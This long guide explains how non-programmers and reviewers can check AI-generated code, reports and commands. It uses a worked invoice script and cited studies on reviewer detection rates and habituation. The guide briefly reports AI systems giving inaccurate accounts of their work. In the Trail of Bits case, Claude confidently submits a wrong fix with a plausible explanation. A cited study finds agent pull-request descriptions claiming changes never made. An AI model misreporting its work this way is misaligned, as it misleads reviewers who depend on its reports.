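*Can chatbots craft correct code?*, from the security company Trail of Bits, shows that code can run without crashing and still be wrong. The company develops Vendetect, a tool that detects code copied from one project into another. When the tool crashed, a user asked Claude for help. Claude blamed a complicated function, rewrote it and submitted the new version with a detailed explanation. The reviewer, who had written the original function months earlier, found the explanation plausible. The new version didn't crash, but it produced empty output and failed the tool's tests.

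The reviewer went back to the original code, reproduced the crash and soon found the cause. The user's project contained two files whose names differed only in the case of a letter, and the user's Mac treated those names as the same. The function that Claude had rewritten was never at fault. Anyone who checked only that the crash was gone would have approved a broken tool. When reviewing a repair, it helps to reproduce the original problem first and then compare the output before and after the repair.

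### Following one invoice

To find out why invoice 7690 appears twice, the analyst follows it through the script and prints the table after each step. The script reads the due date correctly as 25 September, which is before the cut-off of 1 November, so the invoice passes the filter. Up to this point there is one row for it. After the next line, which looks up the email address, there are two:

| Invoice | Who owes the money | Who gets the reminder | Result |
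|---|---|---|---|
| 7690, £1,250.00 | Delta Print, account 1108 | Delta Print, account 1108 | Correct |
| 7690, £1,250.00 | Delta Print, account 1108 | Delta Print, account 1215 | Another firm receives details of the debt |

The script matches invoices to customers by name, so pandas pairs each invoice with every customer of that name. The clerk confirms that the two accounts sharing a name belong to unrelated firms. Matching by account number would prevent the incorrect pairings.

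The same line also drops an invoice when the lookup finds no match for the customer, either because the second file doesn't list that customer or because the two files spell the name differently. The test file doesn't show this problem. The analyst discovers it by changing "Marsh & Sons" to "Marsh and Sons" in one file, after which the script prints two messages instead of three.

The analyst can read all of a 25-line script and also follow one record through it. With a program of several thousand lines, the analyst may only have time to follow a few records, so it makes sense to choose some that should produce a result and some that shouldn't.

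### Checking access, passwords and packages

The clerk asks in the note whether it matters that the password is in the file. It does, because anyone who gets a copy, perhaps from a backup or an old email, can use the mailbox. The analyst has the script prompt for the password each time it runs, which works because the clerk will always be there to type it. The analyst also asks the mail administrator to change the old password and find out whether the script could use a login that can only send mail.

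This last request follows a general rule of giving code only the access it needs. The Thoughtworks team that took over a marketing colleague's video tool found two violations, the public file storage and an account that could create access passes for other systems. The team caught the excessive permissions before running the code. Testing whether the tool could assemble a video would probably have revealed neither problem, because code with too much access usually still works, so it was more useful to ask what each part needed to be able to do.

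Thoughtworks also concluded that telling an AI to write secure code is not enough, because the AI may ignore or misunderstand the instruction. The company recommends automated checks that block insecure code from going into use, in addition to human judgement.

Checking the packages takes less time, since pandas is the only one that doesn't come with Python. The analyst confirms that the installed package is the real pandas and records its version, in case a later one behaves differently. If a coding agent had built the script on the clerk's computer, the analyst would also need to know what else it did there. Fritsche Lab's guide advises checking the commands the agent ran, the packages it installed and any files it left behind, as well as whether it ran the tests or only claimed that the code should work.

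### Trying to make it fail

The analyst now gives the script bad data by changing the due date of invoice 7690 from 25/09/2026 to 25/09/26. Both of the invoice's reminders disappear without a warning, because the script accepts only four-digit years and leaves this date blank.

The consequences could be much worse than one missing reminder. If an update changed the accounts system's date format to 2026-09-25, the script couldn't read any of the dates. The script would report "0 reminders sent", and the clerk might think none were needed.

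Removing the setting `errors="coerce"` makes the script stop at a date it can't read, such as 25/09/26. The script also needs its own check for blank dates. When the analyst tries an empty cell, the invoice still disappears, because pandas treats the cell as missing data and not as an unreadable date.

The analyst also considers what happens if the connection to the mail server breaks after 40 of 100 messages. The script would stop with an error, and running it again would send those 40 customers a second reminder. This should be rare, and the clerk can ask for help before running the script again.

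### Looking for what is missing

Virk and Liu found with their marketing staff that a missing step is easier to overlook than a wrong one. One remedy is to describe in plain language what the code does, without looking at the request, and then compare the description with the request. Maddila and colleagues built this method, which they call backtranslation, into their system at Meta. One model describes the code, and a second compares that description with the intent, checking for instructions the AI didn't follow and changes nobody requested.

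Authors who saw the system's score for these mismatches lowered it by about six points more, on a 100-point scale, than authors who didn't see it. But authors chose whether to use the interface that showed the score, so those who saw it may have been more careful anyway.

For the invoice script, the analyst writes: "Finds every invoice due more than 30 days ago, looks up the customer and sends a reminder for the full amount." The clerk wanted to chase invoices that customers "still owe". The analyst's description leaves out "still" because the script ignores credit notes, which explains the reminder to Marsh & Sons.

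The description has to come from the code, not from the chatbot's summary. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 pull requests written by AI agents and found that 1.7% had descriptions that clearly didn't match the code. The true figure may be higher, because the scoring method missed nearly half of such cases in a hand-checked sample. Among the 432 full or partial mismatches the researchers classified, the most common type, at 45.4%, was a description of changes the agent hadn't made. If a chatbot tells the clerk that the script "now handles credit notes", the analyst still has to find the line that does so.

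### The corrected lines

The export still lacks a column that links credit notes to invoices, so the administrator of the accounts system adds one, called "Applies to", at the analyst's request. The analyst can then replace the password line with these two:

```python
from getpass import getpass
PASSWORD = getpass("Mailbox password: ")
```

The following lines replace everything between reading the files and sending the email:

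```python
items["Due date"] = pd.to_datetime(items["Due date"], format="%d/%m/%Y", errors="coerce")
is_credit = items["Type"] == "Credit note"
unclear = items[items["Due date"].isna() | (is_credit & items["Applies to"].isna())]
if len(unclear):
    raise SystemExit(f"Check documents {unclear['Document no'].tolist()}. Nothing sent.")

credits = items[is_credit].groupby("Applies to")["Amount"].sum()
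invoices = items[items["Type"] == "Invoice"].copy()
invoices["Amount"] = (invoices["Amount"]
                      + invoices["Document no"].map(credits).fillna(0)).round(2)

cutoff = pd.Timestamp.today().normalize() - pd.Timedelta(days=30)
overdue = invoices[(invoices["Amount"] > 0) & (invoices["Due date"] < cutoff)]
overdue = overdue.merge(customers[["Account no", "Email"]], on="Account no",
                        how="left", validate="many_to_one")
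if overdue["Email"].isna().any():
    raise SystemExit("An overdue customer has no email address. Nothing sent.")
```

The first block still turns unreadable dates into blanks, but it now stops and lists the affected documents. It also stops if a credit note has no invoice number, so the clerk can match it first. The second block reduces each invoice by its own credit notes. Credit notes have negative amounts in the file, so adding them lowers the balance.

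The last block finds overdue invoices with a positive balance and looks up each address by account number. It stops if an account appears twice in the customer file or an address is missing. The email's wording also has to change, because the amount is now the balance, not the original total.

On the 1 December file, the new version prints one message, for invoice 7690 to account 1108. The analyst then repeats the clerk's date tests and all of the bad-data tests. Because the analyst wrote these lines and can't review them independently, a second programmer should ideally check them. If nobody is available, the clerk's worked examples are the best independent check.

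### Choosing one of four outcomes

A review should end in a clear decision about one version of the code:

- Approve: the code is fit for its stated purpose, and the requester can use it.
- Approve with conditions: the code is fit for use within certain limits, which the requester must be able to understand and follow.
- Return: the approach is sound, but somebody has to correct specific faults before another review.
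- Rebuild: the approach itself is wrong, or the code is so hard to understand that starting again would be cheaper than repairing it.

The analyst returns the clerk's version for correction. Four faults in 25 lines is a lot, but each has a clear fix and the plan makes sense. The analyst approves the corrected version with conditions. Only the clerk may run it, and if it stops after it starts sending, the clerk must call the analyst before running it again. Any change to the code or the accounts export requires another review, even if the chatbot calls the change minor. The analyst keeps a copy of the approved file with the date and the conditions, so that nobody can later mistake a different version for this one.

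Requesters should allow time for more than one round of review. According to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), two-thirds of human reviews of AI-generated code continued beyond the first round. On average, human reviewers also took 11.8% more rounds to review AI-generated code than code written by people.

The decision to rebuild is probably the hardest one for a non-programmer to accept, because the code may look finished. *Lost in Code Generation* (2025) points out that engineers who build a prototype generally know which shortcuts they took, but many people who vibe code don't. The invoice script might need rebuilding if it kept customers' debts on a public web page, or if the chatbot produced 3,000 lines that nobody could follow.

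The prototype still has value, because it shows what the requester wants. After dealing with the security problems in the video tool, the Thoughtworks team offered it to 150 people at a company event. At Trail of Bits, the reviewer dropped Claude's rewritten function but improved the tool in response to the user's problem, so it now gives a clearer message when two file names clash.

### Explaining the decision to a non-programmer

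"The merge key isn't unique" is a correct explanation of the Delta Print fault, but it means nothing to the clerk, who would probably paste it into the chatbot. Some of the developers whom Newman and colleagues interviewed complained about this pattern, in which the author passes comments to an AI and the reviewer ends up coaching it through someone else. The clerk can't avoid relying on others for the code, so the analyst offers to make the corrections and explains each fault by its effect:

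> I can't approve this version, but the plan is sound and I can fix the script. Please don't run it in the meantime.
>
> 1. We have two customers called Delta Print. The script would send account 1215 a reminder for the £1,250 that account 1108 owes us. I'll make it use account numbers.
> 2. It ignores credit notes, so it would send Marsh & Sons a reminder for £480 they don't owe. I've asked for an extra column in the accounts export to fix this.
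> 3. If it can't read a due date, it skips the invoice without warning you. I'll make it stop and show you which one.
> 4. The mailbox password is in the script, so anyone with a copy has it. I've asked IT to change the password today, and you'll type it in when you run the new version.
>
> When I send the new version, please try your 1 December file again. You should get one reminder, for 7690.

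The clerk can check the first two points against the accounts and test the new version without understanding the code. The message leaves out details that don't affect the clerk, such as the layout of the code. Some reviewers in the survey by Rahman and colleagues had also started sending one clear checklist instead of many separate comments.

The analyst doesn't give the use of AI as a reason for returning the script. Respondents to that survey generally thought stricter treatment was fair when authors left reviewers work they should have done themselves, but not merely because AI had written the code. The clerk supplied a purpose, a worked example and an honest list of problems. The analyst would have returned a script with these four faults whoever had written it.

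## Checking technical content that is not code

The analyst could run the invoice script and watch what it did. Office workers can't test much of what they get from chatbots this way, because a false sentence in a report, for example, never produces an error message. The clerk might ask for a spreadsheet formula, a command that tidies up a folder, an explanation of how the accounts system works, or a report for the directors on why customers pay late.

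The check then has to rest on sources, recalculation or expert judgement, depending on the content:

| Content | Main check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Recompute one figure from the original data | A correct sum that leaves out part of the data |
| Spreadsheet formula | Work out a small case by hand, then change a cell and see whether the result follows | Rows that someone adds later |
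| Configuration command | Run it on a disposable system | Differences between that system and the real one |
| Technical explanation | Find its source, and ask whether the source is current | A step that the source leaves out |
| Report | Trace each important claim to its source | Evidence that the report never mentions |

### Recomputing a figure

Suppose the clerk uploads a list of ten invoices and asks how late customers pay. The chatbot answers that they pay five days late on average. The clerk adds up the days late in the original file and gets 40 days for eight invoices, or five days each, as the chatbot said.

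But the file has ten invoices. The chatbot skipped the other two because the customers haven't paid and the rows have no payment date. Both are already 90 days late, and including them brings the average to (40 + 180) ÷ 10 = 22 days, which will rise until the customers pay. The clerk should therefore check which rows a figure includes as well as the arithmetic. The marketing staff in Virk and Liu's study often overlooked omissions like this one.

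This problem is harder in physics. *PHYRD* (2026), a set of theoretical physics problems for testing AI, warns that matching numbers don't show that the argument behind them is valid.

A formula needs a similar check. The chatbot might offer this one for the total that is more than 30 days overdue, with due dates in column E and amounts in column F:

```
=SUMIFS(F2:F500, E2:E500, "<"&TODAY()-30)
```

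On 1 December the formula gives £1,250 for the clerk's four lines, which is correct (£1,250 + £480 − £480). But the formula stops at row 500. If the real list runs to row 620, it leaves out 120 documents without a warning. To check for this, the clerk can make a copy of the list and add £1,000 to an overdue amount in its last row. The total should rise by £1,000.

### Trying a command safely

The clerk's folder is full of old exports, and the chatbot suggests a Windows command to clear them out:

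```
forfiles /p C:\Exports /s /m *.csv /d -30 /c "cmd /c del @path"
```

This command deletes CSV files that nobody has changed for 30 days, in the Exports folder and every folder inside it. If the customer list is in there and nobody has edited it since October, the command deletes it too, without sending it to the recycle bin.

Replacing `del` with `echo` makes the command list the files instead of deleting them, and the clerk would probably spot customers.csv on the list. The analyst can then run the real command in a virtual machine that holds a copy of the folder. A copy on the clerk's own computer isn't enough, because the command specifies C:\Exports and would still delete the originals.

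Many commands have no harmless version, and a disposable system may not behave like a busy mail server. On a shared system, the person who runs it should make the change, after writing down the current setting and how to restore it.

### Advice from an outdated page

Advice can do damage even when a person carries it out. Amazon's shopping site had several outages in early March 2026, and accounts of the cause differ.

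*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) summarises the press reports. According to the Financial Times, Amazon's site had four serious incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that locked shoppers out of checkout. An internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a months-long series of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss it. CNBC reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, told staff that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shop. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* relays the Financial Times's report that a new rule required junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for all AI-assisted code changes.

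In a statement on its website, Amazon denies that it introduced any such rule. It says that the outages were unrelated to each other, that none involved AI-written code, and that only one involved AI tools. In that outage, an engineer followed "inaccurate advice" that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still calls the cause "unrelated to AI", arguing that its systems let a user's error spread further than it should have. That is a generous reading, since the AI's advice apparently led to the error.

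The press accounts rest on internal documents, and Amazon has an interest in playing down the role of its own tools, so outsiders can't easily tell how many outages involved AI. But even Amazon's version shows that reviewing only AI-written code leaves a gap, because in that version a person made the change and a rule about AI-written code wouldn't have applied to it.

Before acting on technical advice, the requester should ask the chatbot which page it used, open that page, and look for a date and a version number, because the page may accurately describe an older version of the system. If the advice affects something other people depend on, the requester should ask the person who runs the system to confirm it, and should tell them it came from an AI. Someone who hears only "the wiki says so" may assume that a colleague has read and understood the page.

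### Tracing a report's references

In July 2025, the consultancy Deloitte delivered a 237-page report to the Australian government on the system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) describes how Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that the report credited Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university, with a book outside her field. Rudge had never heard of the book, and it didn't exist. According to 1News (2025), he told reporters that the first version of the report contained up to 20 errors.

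Emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), which commissioned the report, show that someone had already looked at the references. Three days before the final version, an official sent Deloitte a list of "formatting issues". Nine items were about broken links and three were about page numbers. The invented books and articles had no links, so checking links couldn't expose them.

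After a journalist passed on an academic's concerns in August, the department checked the references one by one and marked each as accurate or in need of review, with notes such as "Unable to find". Looking up all 141 footnotes would take about 12 hours at an assumed five minutes each, and less in practice because many cite the same works. Rudge needed to know the field to spot the false book while reading, but anyone could have caught it by searching a library catalogue.

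Deloitte could have done an easier check even earlier. In a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) released, Deloitte explained that its staff had used AI at the end of the project to complete and format the citations and to shorten a summary of a court case. They had given the AI their complete source list. Comparing the finished citations with that list should have exposed any title that wasn't on it. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. In an apology in October, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

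Finding that a source exists is only the beginning of tracing a claim. The reviewer should also open it and look for the quotation or figure, then read enough to judge whether it supports the claim. Deloitte's report failed at each of these steps:

- Crawford's book didn't exist.
- The court order was real, but the journalist pointed out that it contained neither the words the report quoted nor the paragraphs it cited for them.
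- An article by the welfare scholar Terry Carney was real but had a different title, and the academic who complained said that it argued against the approach for which Deloitte had cited it. Deloitte disputed this.

The requester can do the first two checks alone. The third may need someone who knows the subject.

Even a careful check can miss errors. The department's table marks another article by Carney as accurate twice, under two different journals, and at least one of those entries is probably wrong. Deloitte's corrected version of September 2025 followed what the firm called a comprehensive independent review, but the page for the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) lists further corrections in February 2026.

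A second set of documents from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) contains its demand for the final instalment of A$97,587.11. CFO Dive reports that Deloitte refunded over A$97,000 of a contract worth about A$440,000. Deloitte maintained that the errors didn't affect its findings. That may be true, but readers who found an invented book in the footnotes had good reason to doubt the rest of the report.

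### Asking what was left out

Tracing a report's references tests only what the report contains. To notice a gap, a reviewer has to know what a good report on the subject would cover. An AI reviewer can help by suggesting what might be missing.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, a study from May 2026, examined how good such suggestions are. In it, 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 separate criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and others from three AI models, which could read any code and extra files submitted with a paper and could make at most five criticisms of each paper. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had supported it with enough evidence.

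| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human for each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human for each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers made more false criticisms than the best human, but their correct ones were more often important. In the last column, only GPT-5.2 beat the best human by a margin that chance would not easily explain. The limit of five may have helped the models, because human reviewers made about nine criticisms on average and included more minor ones. Importance is also partly subjective. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed on its correctness 86% of the time but on its significance only 60%.

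About a quarter of the AI criticisms were ones that no human reviewer had raised, and most of those were correct. But all three models together raised less than half of the humans' criticisms. Among pairs of criticisms from two different models, 21% made the same point, compared with 3% for two people, so a second AI reviewer adds less than a second human.

The scientists' comments suggest how to use an AI's list of gaps. One common mistake was to report something as missing when it was there. Claude Opus 4.5 reported that an air pollution study hadn't corrected a known bias, although the paper gave the equation for the correction. A requester can catch many of these mistakes by searching the document. The scientists' most common complaint was that the AI lacked knowledge of the field's norms. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for omitting details that CERN ordinarily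 keeps internal, which only someone from the field would know. These models are about a year old, and newer ones may overlook things in long documents less often.

### When the expert and the model disagree

When experts and AI agents disagreed in *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), the experts were often the ones who had made the mistake. Physicists supplied 50 unpublished research calculations with their own solutions, and the researchers gave the problems to five AI agents. They asked for numerical answers because numbers are easier to compare than formulas, which people can write in many ways.

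The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 of the 50 problems, but its score looked lower at first because several of its answers differed from the experts'. When the researchers went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and each corrected solution agreed with Astra's. The check may have missed problems where the expert and Astra made the same mistake, since matching answers would not have prompted a second look.

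So when this agent and an expert disagreed, the expert was usually wrong. That result doesn't hold for every model or question. GLM 5.3, another agent, solved only 21 of the problems under the same conditions. Without web access, Astra wrongly rejected two problems as impossible. The problems were also all well-defined calculations, unlike the question of when a firm should chase a good customer.

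A reviewer who disagrees with a model should therefore look for a test that doesn't rest on the authority of either:

1. Write down the question that each of them answered, with any assumptions. Two of the physics problems hadn't fully specified their conventions, so the researchers had to accept more than one answer.
2. Find the smallest case in which the two answers differ.
3. Settle that case with something that neither of them produced, such as an original record, a calculation by hand or a trial run.

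The first step is sometimes enough. Suppose the credit manager's figure for how late customers pay is 22 days and the chatbot's is five. Both calculations are correct, and the figures differ only because one includes unpaid invoices. The clerk needs to decide which figure the directors want.

In other cases, a trial can settle the question in a few minutes. Suppose the analyst says the clean-up command deletes files that are exactly 30 days old, but the chatbot keeps answering that it deletes only older ones. The analyst puts a file of exactly that age in the virtual machine and runs the version of the command that lists files without deleting them. The file is on the list, so the analyst is right.

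Asking the chatbot whether it is sure doesn't count as a test. If no test exists, as with a dispute over what a scholar meant, a second expert can read the source before hearing either opinion. If that doesn't settle the matter, whoever acts on the answer should know it is disputed and prefer the option that is easier to reverse.

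## How much human review misses

The analyst found all four faults left in the clerk's script, which is better than reviewers usually do. A reviewer's detection rate is the share of the faults present that the reviewer finds. To measure it, researchers need work whose faults they already know, so they mostly plant the faults themselves and count how many each reviewer finds.

### What competent people find

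Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, gave 60 students of information systems a spreadsheet containing eight errors. They first inspected it alone, with measures in place to stop them from rushing. On average they found 63% of the errors, or about five of the eight, and they were overconfident about how well they had done. They then inspected the spreadsheet again in groups of three, which raised the figure to 83%. No group found a new error in its meeting. The groups only pooled what their members had already found alone, and one group left out an error that a member had found.

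If every error had been equally easy to find and the three people had searched independently, all three would have missed an error only 5% of the time (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37), so the groups would have found about 95% of the errors. They found fewer because some kinds of error were hard for nearly everyone to find. Extra reviewers help, but people with similar training tend to overlook similar things.

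Those reviewers were students checking a spreadsheet. An earlier paper by Panko cites experiments in which people caught about half of the errors in program code.

Professional programmers find well-known flaws much more often than obscure ones. For *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people, most of them software professionals, to review about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' holidays. The code accepted input from users without checking it. One version put whatever the user typed straight into a database command, so an attacker could add extra commands. This well-known flaw is called SQL injection, and 52 of 80 people (65%) found it. In the other version, a user could gain an advantage by entering a negative number where only a positive one made sense. Only 14 of 66 people (21%) found that flaw, although checking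 the input would fix both.

The researchers then told everyone who had missed the flaw that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let them look again. Another 13 people found the SQL injection and another 7 found the negative number, but 60 of the 146 never found their flaw. The code also contained an ordinary bug, and several people who missed the negative number said they had mistaken this bug for the vulnerability, so finding one fault can apparently stop people from looking for others.

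Most programmers would notice the password in the clerk's script, because it is a textbook fault. The missing credit notes are more like the negative number, because a programmer could easily think it sensible to leave them out.

### What reviewers find when someone asks

Reviewers also miss problems because nobody asked them to look for them. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 people 160 lines of Java that registered users for a web service. If the database returned an error, the code copied the user's email address and password into a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break. Some participants received no special instructions. The rest learned that the researchers were interested in security, and some of them also had to work through a checklist, either a general one with 22 items or a short one written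 for this code.

| Instructions | People | Found the password in the log | Found the weak protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a general checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a tailored checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Only one person noticed the password in the log without being prompted, and that person worked for a bank that emails its staff warnings about this kind of mistake. A short instruction therefore helped far more than either checklist, but about half of the people who knew what to look for still missed the password.

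Reviewers may do better at work than these volunteers, who reviewed strangers' code for a $5 donation to charity and couldn't question the author as the analyst questioned the clerk. They may also do worse, because the code in the study was short and the researchers had removed people who didn't finish or barely tried. Paying reviewers doesn't seem to solve the problem. In an earlier experiment that Braz and colleagues cite, 30 hired developers looked for seven known vulnerabilities in a small web application. None of them found all seven, and more experienced developers didn't necessarily do better. Those who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones.

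SmartBear, which sells code review software, gives a far more optimistic figure. Its *Best Practices for Code Review* says a careful review of 200 to 400 lines will find 70% to 90% of the defects. Panko's groups of three reached that range, but none of the individual rates above did.

The earlier cost calculation for the invoice script assumed that a reviewer finds half of the serious faults, which is somewhere in the middle of these results. For faults like the negative number, 20% would be more realistic, which raises the loss at which a £160 review pays for itself from £3,200 to £8,000. This is a better reason to spend a few minutes telling the reviewer what to look for than to skip the review of a risky script, since the low rate also means that more faults will survive whatever the clerk does.

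### How fast anyone can read

The usual advice on reading speed comes from a study that SmartBear ran at Cisco, the network equipment company, with its own review tool. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* summarises the results. Over ten months ending in 2006, 50 developers reviewed every change to a conferencing product, and the tool recorded 2,500 reviews. Reviewers found far fewer defects per line when a change was longer than about 200 lines, and fewer when they read faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour. The article recommends reviewing no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes.

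Nobody knew how many defects the Cisco code contained, so finding few defects per line could mean that the reviewers missed a lot or that the code was clean. Long changes, for example, may simply include more routine code. This study alone also can't support SmartBear's promised detection rate of 70% to 90%, because calculating that rate requires the total number of defects. The limits on review speed are still plausible and useful for planning.

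At 200 to 400 lines an hour, a reviewer needs 5 to 10 hours, spread over at least four sittings, to read 2,000 lines. A coding agent can write that much in minutes. A reviewer with only one free hour would have to read 2,000 lines an hour to finish. That is twice the speed at which, according to the article, a reviewer probably isn't looking at the code at all.

The clerk's original script is about 25 lines long and takes less than eight minutes to read at the slower speed. The analyst spent much longer, mainly on questions, tests and repairs. The reading times are therefore a minimum, and a requester who sends 2,000 lines on Friday afternoon and hopes to use them on Monday has not left enough time for a proper review.

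### The arithmetic of layers

Using several kinds of check helps, though less than people tend to expect. Suppose a program has ten faults. Automated tools find four of them, and a reviewer then finds half of the other six, so three faults get through. In general, the number that gets through is

N × (1 − a) × (1 − b)

Here N is the number of faults at the start, a is the share the tools find, and b is the share of the remaining faults that the reviewer finds. In the example, 10 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 3.

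b applies only to the faults the tools miss. Tools tend to find faults that fit a known pattern, and people find those more easily too. A reviewer who would find five of the ten faults unaided might therefore find mostly the same ones as the tools. Suppose that, on average, 3.5 of those five are among the four the tools have already caught. The reviewer then finds only 1.5 of the remaining six, or a quarter, and 4.5 faults get through on average (10 × 0.6 × 0.75).

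So a reviewer's detection rate in an experiment is probably too high for work that has already been through a scanner and an AI review. Directing the reviewer to what the other checks can't detect raises b. For the invoice script, ten minutes of the analyst's time is better spent checking the lookup by customer name than searching again for passwords.

### What repetition does

All of these experiments tested people on one piece of work. An analyst known for checking colleagues' scripts may see several a week, and two tendencies could lead them to miss a larger share of errors. Automation bias means accepting a machine's output with too little scrutiny, and it can affect even the first script. Habituation means reviewing less carefully after approving many similar items.

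*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on habituation. The study followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests (proposed code changes) written by AI agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. These people submitted 11,429 reviews over seven months in 2025. They approved 27.9% of the changes in the first tenth of their experience with AI-written pull requests and 42.4% in the last tenth. The share of reviews that asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and the number of comments on particular lines of code fell by 22%.

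A simpler comparison of each person's earlier and later reviews gives a smaller rise, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and the rest didn't change.

Yu and colleagues checked some innocent explanations. The changes didn't get shorter. A reviewer's experience predicted approval much better than the date did, which counts against a general improvement in the agents over those months. Reviewers weren't becoming more lenient with everybody either, because the approval rate for human-written changes in the same projects fell over roughly the same period. They conclude that habituation under a growing workload fits the pattern best.

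The paper's main argument that people were reviewing less carefully is that they wrote fewer comments. This argument is weaker than it seems, because a comment usually records a problem, and an equally careful reviewer will write fewer comments if there are fewer problems.

### What volume does

Reviewers can also run out of time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. The company met the goal in ten months. By then it was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so the load on each reviewer had doubled. The typical pull request had also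 grown from 35 changed lines to 61, so the amount each reviewer had to read had more than doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Only a human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer kept writing about three reviews with comments a month, while the number of changes they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of attention for proper reviews and to have approved most of the extra work with just a click. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading that found no problems.

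Automation bias doesn't explain this well. He and colleagues also compared AI-written changes with other changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for the size of the change. The AI-written ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. In the eye-tracking study described earlier, reviewers also spent longer on code they believed an AI had written. Reviewers seem wary enough of AI, but they have too much code to read.

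Human review has also thinned in public projects. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined more than 2,000 open-source code collections from organisations that work on AI, comparing early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the three quarters up to June 2026. About 80% of the changes with no sign of AI use still got a human review, the same as before, but reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines reviewed. By June 2026, that rate had fallen to 46% of its early-2024 level for those changes and to 36% for changes with signs of AI use.

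The amount of human comment per line falls when people submit more lines and reviewers do the same amount of work. Regular contributors had nearly tripled their output, so reviewers may not have been working any less. But the average line still got less human comment than before, which is what matters to anyone who relies on the code.

Counting whether a human took part in a review can completely hide a change in how people review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written and human-written pull requests within the same projects. People visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of the AI-written ones and 30.8% of the human-written ones. But among the pull requests that had any review, humans alone had reviewed only 8% of the AI-written ones and 25% of the human-written ones. About a quarter of the human comments on AI-written changes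 were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix an error, compared with under 2% on human-written changes.

Duma and colleagues had to count a silent approval as no review, because the public record doesn't show whether the reviewer checked anything before approving. The clerk's manager can't tell either if they see only the word "approved".

### Whether the code simply got better

Reviewers should approve more changes if the changes get better, and AI agents did improve during these studies. A reviewer who has seen 50 good changes from the same agent also has some reason to trust the next one. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality, and they accept that better code would justify the rise in approvals.

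The best evidence for this reading comes from the company study. He and colleagues would expect developers to have withdrawn more merged changes if weaker reviews had let more bad code through. Instead, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Authors were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next two weeks. These results are reassuring about sudden disasters, but both measures miss faults that nobody has noticed yet and working code that is hard to maintain.

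Steady results can also hide worse reviews. Suppose that 20 of every 100 changes are faulty and the reviewer catches half of them, so ten get through. A year later the AI is better and only 15 are faulty, but the reviewer has become used to approving changes and catches five, so ten still get through. The number of withdrawn changes stays the same, although the reviewer's detection rate has dropped from 50% to 33% and the firm has lost much of the benefit of the better AI.

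Separating the two explanations requires measuring the faults that go into the review as well as those that come out. One way is to plant a few known faults among the real changes and see whether reviewers find fewer of them after 200 approvals than after ten. Another is to take a random sample of old changes from both periods, including rejected ones, and give them to new reviewers who don't know the dates or the original decisions. The comparison still works if the new reviewers miss about the same share of faults in both periods. I expect that better code and less careful reading both contribute.

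### When a required review gives false assurance

Some critics think that requiring a human check can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveys 41 such policies and argues that people mostly can't do the checking the policies require. He says the requirement then makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt, and lets the agency and the supplier avoid responsibility when something goes wrong.

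The same argument applies to offices. A manager who would never let an unread script email customers may agree once somebody has signed it off. If the review can't be relied on to catch errors, the firm is worse off than with no review, because without the sign-off it would have kept to a version that only lists overdue invoices.

Suppose that 10 of every 100 scripts have a serious fault and that reviewers never reject a good one. A reviewer who catches half of the faulty scripts approves 95, of which 5.3% are faulty. One who catches a quarter approves 97.5 on average, of which 7.7% are faulty. One who approves everything unread passes all 100, of which 10% are faulty. All three reviewers report the scripts they pass to the manager as "approved".

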